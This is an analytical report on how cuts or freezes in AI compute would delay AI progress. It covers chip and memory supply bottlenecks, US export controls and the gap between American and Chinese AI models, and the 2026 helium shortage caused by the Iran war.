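The analysis assumes that the developer cuts compute for training, experiments and automated researchers by the same proportion. It would lose less if it could find a better way to divide the compute. But the analysis also treats training as one continuous run. If some improvements required training a new model from scratch, rebuilding the old model's capability with a tenth of the chips would take far longer.

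The sixfold figure also applies only while the cut lasts. If compute immediately resumed growing fivefold a year, it would return to its former level in about 17 months. The delay also depends on when the cut happens. In another informal calculation, removing 90% of the leading developer's present and future compute, together with an attack on the chip supply chain, would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but by six months if the cut came shortly before the system would have finished training.

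### Postponing one training run

In late 2026, Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay.

The effect is small because Anthropic keeps all its chips and continues its other research during the six-week delay. Better methods found in that time can still go into the model when training starts. This makes the delay very different from losing computing power for six weeks.

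Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. According to Lifland, following this rule throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 14-day wait delays automation more than a six-week postponement does because it recurs with every model and slows the loop in which each model helps build the next.

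A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed for the whole industry, would delay the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. This estimate is based on the generous assumptions that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland considers all of these figures highly uncertain.

### Why the models disagree

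The table sets these results beside an opposing one from Forethought, which models what happens after AI has fully automated AI research.

| Model | Shock | Key assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's compute growth slows from about 2028 | Only experiment compute drives algorithms | One-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, not 2029; 7 years' delay at 80% |
| The same, with diminishing returns | The same | Each increase in compute lengthens horizons by less | One-week tasks delayed by 7 years, not 2 |
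| AI Futures Model | Freeze at the start of 2027 | Ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort | Automated Coder in 2039, not 2030 |
| AI Futures Model | Freeze at the start of 2029 | The same | Automated Coder in March 2031, not 2030 |
| Modified AI Futures Model | Tenfold cut, then a freeze | New algorithms improve only new training | 6 times slower than a freeze alone |
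| Lifland | One training run starts six weeks late | All other research continues | 2 to 3 days' delay |
| Forethought | No growth in compute after full automation | AI labour drives algorithms | About a 60% chance that software progress accelerates |

Much of the spread in estimates comes from differences in the shocks they consider, and the rest comes mainly from disagreement about what drives research. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research effort brings about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.95 for each doubling of experiment compute. Although these numbers are close, progress without new chips can accelerate in Forethought's model but almost stops in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

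This is because better software can increase the input in Forethought's model but not the one in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Forethought's input is the work of AI researchers, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. The loop can therefore continue until software nears its physical limits, which Forethought places between a million-fold and 10¹⁶-fold above the efficiency at full automation. Whitfill and colleagues' input is experiment compute, measured in FLOP. Better software can keep a fixed set of chips busier, but it can't otherwise increase the number of FLOP they perform in a month.

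The AI Futures Model falls between these positions because it gives AI labour a real but limited role. Its results should move towards Forethought's if researchers can learn more from each experiment, and towards those of Whitfill and colleagues if new methods must be tested in runs that use the whole cluster.

The estimates also disagree partly because they measure delays to different milestones. METR's horizon has no endpoint, so a compute slowdown delays longer tasks by more. The Automated Coder is a single threshold, and a shock can do little to postpone it if it arrives shortly before the threshold is reached. The same freeze can therefore delay the automation of coding only slightly but delay AI that surpasses people at everything by much longer.

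## What limits compute growth in ordinary times

Every estimate of how much a shock would delay AI progress depends on how fast compute would have grown without it. AI developers already can't buy as many chips as they want, mainly because the factories that make chip parts take years to build.

### From design to electricity

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most AI chips and send the designs to TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon discs called wafers, then cuts the wafers into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. The printing requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

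A logic die also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. Three companies make almost all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts logic dies and HBM side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them, a step called advanced packaging.

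The finished chips go into servers in a data centre, which needs electricity and cooling. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts with its share of the other equipment. A million of them therefore need about 1.7 gigawatts, more than many power stations produce.

The slowest step in the supply chain limits how many chips can be made. If memory makers can supply only enough HBM for a million chips, only a million can be finished, even if TSMC can make logic dies for two million.

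### The tightest step in late 2026

The bottleneck in AI chip production has moved several times. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main shortage during 2025. By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027.

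Logic wafers were at first easier to get than HBM. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, while more HBM required new production capacity.

Outbidding other industries is getting harder. According to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make the newest AI chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. They have run near or above 100% since late 2025, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. TSMC's chief executive has said that supply will not meet demand until 2027.

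CNAS also reports that electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, before chips took its place. The main constraint differs between companies. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

Memory was probably still the tightest constraint in late 2026, with 3-nanometre wafers close behind. In September, an executive at the research firm TechInsights said the shortage would last much longer than a few quarters, as Park (2026) reported in iNews24. In November, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) described a global memory supply crunch, and *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) linked soaring prices for graphics chips to scarce DRAM.

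### A shortage caused by demand

Memory is scarce because demand has outrun growing production. CNAS reports that the total bandwidth of HBM supplied has risen more than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens grows about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it relies on token totals from Google and other providers, which don't disclose their models' sizes.

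HBM also takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so each wafer that a manufacturer moves to HBM reduces the total amount of memory it can make. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Analysts cited by CNAS expected the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

Memory makers could have prevented some of this by building more factories in 2023 and 2024, but they were losing money and cut investment instead. They were also cautious because repeated cycles of shortage and overbuilding had reduced the industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Howell (2026) discusses the risk of renewed overcapacity in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, which would shift part of that risk to the customers.

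During a shortage of this kind, compute still grows, but more slowly than buyers would like. Factories also have little spare capacity, so if one stops, the others cannot quickly replace its output.

### Lead times

Lead time is the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it. Epoch AI argues that lead times get longer as AI companies grow, because larger investments require things that take longer to build.

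| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

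Upgrading a chip factory takes two years because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and the factory then has to install them and raise the share of chips that work. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits and preparation.

Long lead times slow investment because returns are uncertain. Investors prefer to build something, see what it earns and then decide on the next step, rather than spend a thousand times as much at once. The longer each project takes, the longer they wait for that information. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

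In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI calculates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same delay. On a logarithmic scale, a 2.2-fold increase is about a third of a tenfold increase, so each 2.2-fold increase adds four months to the lead time. If the first takes 16 months instead of 12, the second 20, and so on up to 32 months for the fifth, the five increases take ten years instead of five. They would bring OpenAI's compute to about $770 billion. Epoch AI thinks the effect could be half as large, in which case they would take seven and a half years.

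The argument has weak points, some of which Epoch AI itself raises. Companies can start on permits before they have funding, and xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Investors may also commit money before they see results, and they seem to be doing so. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, although these cover more than AI chips. OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold trend Epoch AI started from.

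Waiting for proof of demand has mattered more among suppliers. TSMC and the big memory makers had lower capital expenditure in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. TSMC's chief executive has said he is "very nervous" about whether the demand is real. TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, but factories it starts now will produce few chips before 2028.

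### The limit on longer training runs

Training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because to finish by a given date, a longer run has to start earlier, with fewer chips and older methods.

Suppose the chips and methods available to new training runs together become g times as productive each year, but a developer can't upgrade them during a run. The best run length is then 1 ÷ ln g years, which is just under nine months if g is 4 and about 17 months if g is 2. A slowdown in chip or algorithm improvement would therefore make longer runs worthwhile, which would slightly reduce the harm from the slowdown.

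Training compute is growing fivefold a year, but that should slow to about 3.6-fold when training runs stop getting longer, around 2027. If developers also stopped gaining a larger share of the world's chips, growth would fall towards 2.5-fold, the rate at which the computing power of new chips is growing. That rate has come down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

The slower compute normally grows, the longer it takes to recover from a shock. Losing half of all compute sets it back about five months when compute grows fivefold a year, but nine months when it grows 2.5-fold.

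### A 2024 forecast checked

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It concluded that a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by 2030. The table gives the largest run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
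|---|---|
| Electricity, using many sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

The forecast has held up well so far. Fourfold yearly growth from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 5×10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that month. Reaching 2×10²⁹ FLOP requires another 400-fold increase.

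The forecast expected data-centre sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the largest known site passed 1 gigawatt by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, and at that pace it would reach 5 gigawatts in 2028. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. As of June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to overtake Colossus 2 until October 2027, but three much larger ones were due by January 2028. If they open on time, the long-run trend will slow only slightly.

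Epoch AI expected electricity to limit compute growth first, followed by chips. Electricity did come first, but developers found ways to get more of it. A gas power plant costs roughly $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, and the H100 chips that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000, so developers can afford new plants. New transmission lines take about ten years to build, and a new plant waits around five years for a grid connection. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, so developers can avoid much of the delay by generating power on site.

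The chip forecast was less accurate about the details. Epoch AI correctly identified packaging and HBM as near-term bottlenecks but did not expect a shortage of logic wafers. It forecast that the number of AI chips made each year would grow by 30% to 100%. The total computing power of new chips has grown 2.5-fold a year, and each chip has become about 1.6 times as powerful a year. This implies that the number of chips has grown by roughly 56% a year, which is within the forecast range.

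The forecast training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s, about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimated for the world in May 2026. In *AI in 2030*, published after the forecast, Epoch AI still considers continued growth feasible. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

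### What the spending buys

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together reported over $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the total from company reports. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in all of 2026. Not all of this spending goes to AI chips. About 35% of Google's infrastructure spending in the quarter went to data centres rather than servers and networking, and only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion was for its cloud business.

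The analyst firm TrendForce also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies. It forecasts capital expenditure of $957 billion for the nine companies in 2026, up 106%, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, up 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

Compute usually grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more performance over time. Performance per dollar has grown about 1.3-fold a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. Spending growth of 84% would then buy about 2.4 times as much new compute as the year before, close to the measured 2.5-fold growth. With TrendForce's figure of 60% spending growth, new compute in 2027 would be about 2.1 times that of 2026. If more expensive components cancelled the usual improvement in performance per dollar, it would be only 1.6 times.

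They appear to be cancelling some of it. Renting an H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. The four big chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for two-thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the designers' component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

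Part of that increase paid for more memory in each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its H200. More and faster memory makes chips better at inference without raising the number of FLOP they can perform. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting only FLOP therefore understates what the money bought for inference, though not for most training.

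### Earlier predictions of a slowdown

In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that the compute used in the largest AI projects was doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly 11-fold a year. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, replied that this growth would be hard to sustain, so AI progress might soon slow. Growth in compute did slow, to doubling about every five months, but AI kept improving rapidly.

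The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made a stronger prediction in *AI and Compute* (2022). It thought developers would almost certainly fail to maintain the past decade's growth in compute because they could not sufficiently manage three problems: the high cost of training, the limited supply of AI chips, and congestion between processors in very large runs. By CSET's figures, compute had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or about 5.3-fold a year. It has grown about fivefold a year since then, so the predicted slowdown has not happened.

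CSET was right that costs would rise, but companies were willing to pay them, partly because AI began to earn large revenues. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. Whether cost limits compute growth now depends on revenue keeping up with spending, which has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Chip supply limited compute growth less than CSET expected, because AI used only a small part of the world's chipmaking capacity. Production of AI chips could grow much faster than the number of factories as long as designers could take capacity from other products. AI now uses most of the world's DRAM and nearly all of its HBM, so CSET's argument about chip supply is stronger today than it was in 2022.

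Communication between chips can limit the size of training runs, because chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange their results. Developers can process more text between exchanges, but beyond some point this makes training less efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that the problem becomes serious above 2×10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, developers will reach that level around the end of 2027. Better ways of training on large batches of text could postpone the problem.

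In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin pointed out that ordinary DRAM had become only 30 times as fast in 20 years, while processors had become 90,000 times as fast. If memory speed limited training, compute could grow only threefold by 2030, and something like GPT-5 might not appear until 2040. Constantin treated this as one scenario and discussed ways around it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and training Grok 4 had already taken 25 times as much compute as training GPT-4.

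The calculation underestimated how far developers could get by buying more chips, since each chip has its own memory and adds to the total speed. Constantin also noted that HBM was far faster than ordinary DRAM but cost about 40 times as much per gigabyte. AI companies paid the higher price, and their orders have since exceeded what factories can make.

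## Chinese laboratories under export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a real-world test of AI development with restricted compute. Since October 2022 the US government has limited China's access to the best AI chips, while American developers have bought as many as the factories could make. Chinese developers' compute has still kept growing, so the controls test the effect of slower growth in compute rather than no growth.

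### The controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which did training calculations about as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. BIS restricted the H800 too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese designers need for their own AI chips.

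The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 but, City Journal reports, reversed the decision after Nvidia's chief executive lobbied the president. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider, case by case, exports of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), caps sales to China of each chip it covers at half the number sold in the US.

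Large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips would have undone much of the restriction. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell to zero in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, so few chips seem to have reached China through such sales.

Chinese companies could also use chips in other countries. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported concern that they had obtained advanced Nvidia chips through subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023 (CM Trade Law, 2026).

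Chinese companies could still rent computing power until a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule took effect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nearly all the evidence on Chinese models predates the rule.

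### How much less compute

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites for Epoch AI. They used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. From Huawei's past sales, they inferred that the three buildings already running probably held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

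A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100. Horinger therefore has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimate that this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. It would be 5% if Colossus 2 has the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI gives elsewhere. Repeating Grok 4's training would take about six months at Horinger, under the same assumptions that give ten days at Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

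The national gap is similar. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at about seven times. China is further behind in producing its own chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Nvidia should meanwhile extend its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory.

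China has more compute than its factories could supply, because its developers have also used foreign chips.

| Source of compute | Estimate | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 910C, sold by March 2026 | 907,000 chips | 690,000 |
| Capacity rented abroad in 2026 | – | 1 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | 1.5 gigawatts | 880,000 |

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) attributes the rental figure to the South China Morning Post and also gives a forecast, made before the November rule, of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The estimate for restricted chips is from SemiAnalysis. The conversion assumes that each chip used as much power as an H100 with its supporting equipment, and newer chips would do more. But ChinaTechNews' commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) values the restricted chips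 in China at $10 billion, whereas 1.5 gigawatts of H100s would cost about $25 billion.

The rows add up to about 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or 13% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world total in May 2026. This sum is rough and leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought legally. On these figures, nearly three-quarters of the compute came from foreign chips, so Huawei's output is a poor measure of how much compute Chinese developers had.

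Comparisons between companies vary much more. According to Parrack, a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, while Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) cites an estimate that the gap is more than 36 times for DeepSeek. Export controls are only part of the cause. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a committee of the US Congress, also pointed to a lack of capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Companies with less money can also buy less data and hire fewer researchers, so compute doesn't explain all of a gap in capability.

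### The gap in capability

Every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14, in data to about the end of 2025. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of 4 months, or 8 index points, according to Epoch AI.

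At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would equal seven months, not four. Such differences arise because developers release models at irregular intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly, so the measured gap depends on whether the model is compared with the earlier leader that scored just above it or the one just below. Fitting a smooth line to each country's scores avoids that choice.

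Several measures suggested near parity between the US and China in 2026. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). When the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the American lead could shrink to weeks. But percentages can't be converted into months of lead, and even a large difference in ability looks small on a test where both models score close to the maximum.

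In May, private tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation showed a wider gap, with DeepSeek about eight months behind. A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but added that a less charitable reader might distrust an American agency whose tests nobody else can run.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models seems to have widened since the summer. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind in January and 18 points behind in December, when it scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Part of the increase came from a change in the test. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis added harder software and science tasks and more unpublished questions in late October, and that a Kimi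 model that had ranked fourth dropped sharply. But Huxiu reports that the gap then grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 and the best Chinese score by 1.

That period is too short to establish a trend, since a single release can change the ranking. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months. Most estimates in months therefore fall between four and nine.

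### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have published many of the methods they use to save compute. DeepSeek's V2, a mixture-of-experts model released in 2024, used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that V2 performed better than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, which used every parameter for each token, and cost 42.5% less to train.

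V2 also used a method called multi-head latent attention. As a language model writes, it stores numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. With long texts, these numbers fill up scarce memory. DeepSeek's method compresses them, which reduced the memory they need by 93.3%. Together with other changes, this let the same hardware produce up to 5.76 times as many tokens. It helps most with serving customers and with reinforcement learning, where the model has to write many answers.

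For V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which can in principle double the speed. In its tests, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers. The final training took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s and cost an estimated $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

Moonshot improved a different part of training, the optimiser. In 2025 its researchers reported that Muon reached the same loss as a standard optimiser with about 52% of the compute. Keller Jordan and others had developed Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, and Moonshot adapted it to much larger models.

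Even if the three savings in training multiplied fully, they would cut the chip time for a run by less than sevenfold. They also don't give Chinese developers a lasting advantage, because American companies can read the same papers. Chinese models are no longer reliably cheaper to use. According to Huxiu's figures, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01 a task.

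The heads of these laboratories don't think better methods have replaced compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times the compute for the same result, because their training methods and their use of data were each half as efficient as the best abroad. In its report on V3.2 (2025), DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge to less training compute and planned to use more. Executives at a lagging company have some reason to blame its chips, but these statements are also consistent with the scaling laws.

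Export controls limit experiments more than individual training runs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any single run. Horinger alone could in principle supply the chip-hours needed to train V3 in a day and a half. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported on caution among Chinese AI leaders. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a great deal into research for the next generation.

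Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are starting to be useful for training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors.

### Following and leading

Compute at the frontier grows so fast that even a large shortfall causes only a modest delay, so developers with much less compute can lag by only a few months. The table shows how far behind a developer would be if it had the leader's methods and its training runs were smaller in proportion to its total compute. It assumes that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example.

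| Compute gap | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| 3.5 times (Parrack, leading companies) | 6 months |
| 9 times (Parrack, national totals) | 11 months |
| 36 times (Huxiu, DeepSeek) | 17 months |

The observed average lag of seven months corresponds to a compute gap of about 4.3 times. If the actual gap between companies is 3.5 times, the Chinese laboratories' record is no evidence that compute matters less than the scaling laws imply. If it is 36 times, DeepSeek has made up a factor of about eight by means other than compute.

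Better methods may explain Chinese laboratories' progress, but a follower can also save compute by learning from the leader. By the estimate cited earlier, about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments to find out what works. A follower that knew the results could, in principle, repeat the final runs with a tenth of the compute. It can learn some of those results from published papers and from what new models can do, and it can train on the leader's outputs. Parrack warns that China could close much of the American lead overnight by copying models or stealing their weights and methods.

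Parrack also estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If Chinese developers had to make every discovery themselves at that disadvantage, they would fall nearly six months further behind each year, or 17 months over three years. Between 2023 and 2025 the gap never exceeded 14 months and averaged seven. Parrack's estimate applies to a time when AI does much of the research, so the disadvantage was probably smaller in those years. Still, the comparison suggests that borrowed knowledge made up for some of the missing compute.

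A shortage that hit every developer would remove that help, because nobody would be ahead to learn from. The Chinese experience therefore shows how closely a developer with less compute can follow an advancing frontier, but it probably understates the damage a worldwide freeze would do.

A Chinese model at the top of a broad index would be much better evidence that compute matters less than people suppose, if its developer had used far less R&D compute than its rivals and had not trained on their outputs. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led a ranking for agentic coding in mid-2026, but that ranking covers only one kind of work. New methods from Chinese laboratories would also be evidence if American developers adopted them, because they would show that a laboratory with few chips can advance the frontier.

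The November rule may provide a cleaner test. If Chinese developers lose their rented chips and still stay four to nine months behind through 2028, compute probably matters less than the models in this field assume. A widening gap would be harder to interpret, because American companies are also trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, as 祁 describes. Chinese developers may therefore lose access to compute and to those outputs at the same time.

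## War and the supply of chips

A war could stop the flow of chips to every country at once, a larger shock than export controls, which slowed the flow to one country. In 2026, the Iran war cut off about 30% of the world's supply of helium, which chipmakers need, but AI chip production seems to have escaped serious harm. A war over Taiwan would be far worse, because it could stop the factories that make nearly all AI chips.

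### The helium shortage of 2026

Normal commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, stopped on 28 February 2026, according to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reports that an attack in March damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas export plant, and that the plant was still running at reduced capacity in late September. Before these disruptions, Qatar produced about 30% of the world's helium, which it extracts from natural gas.

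Chipmakers use helium mainly to control heat. Etching circuits into a wafer heats it, so the machine passes helium behind the wafer to carry the heat to a cooled plate. Helium does this better than any other unreactive gas. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes the physicist Moses Chan, who thinks neon could replace helium but might cost 10,000 times as much.

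Taiwan was badly exposed to the war. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the island's chipmakers got nearly 88% of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. The war also threatened Taiwan's electricity. The island imports 97% of its energy, including liquefied natural gas from the Gulf, according to Semafor's *Iran war threatens global chip supply* (2026). TSMC uses more than 10% of Taiwan's electricity, according to Wccftech's *Middle East conflict could trigger a black swan for chips*.

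A temporary Chinese export ban made it harder to find other suppliers, but by July the US had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Stockpiles gave chipmakers time to switch suppliers. Early in the war, the memory maker SK Hynix had said there was "almost no chance" of disruption because of its inventory and varied suppliers.

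No evidence has emerged that the helium shortage reduced the output of AI chips, although small losses could have gone unreported. *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan had avoided broad disruption as of the end of July. A chemist interviewed by Marketplace in November had heard of no plant closures, but one of the three helium suppliers to the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor was rationing its deliveries.

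Chipmakers probably coped because 70% of the world's helium was still available and they use less than half of the total. Helium is also a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip, so chipmakers can outbid most other buyers. But Asian factories now rely heavily on American helium, and the US government sold its own reserve in 2024.

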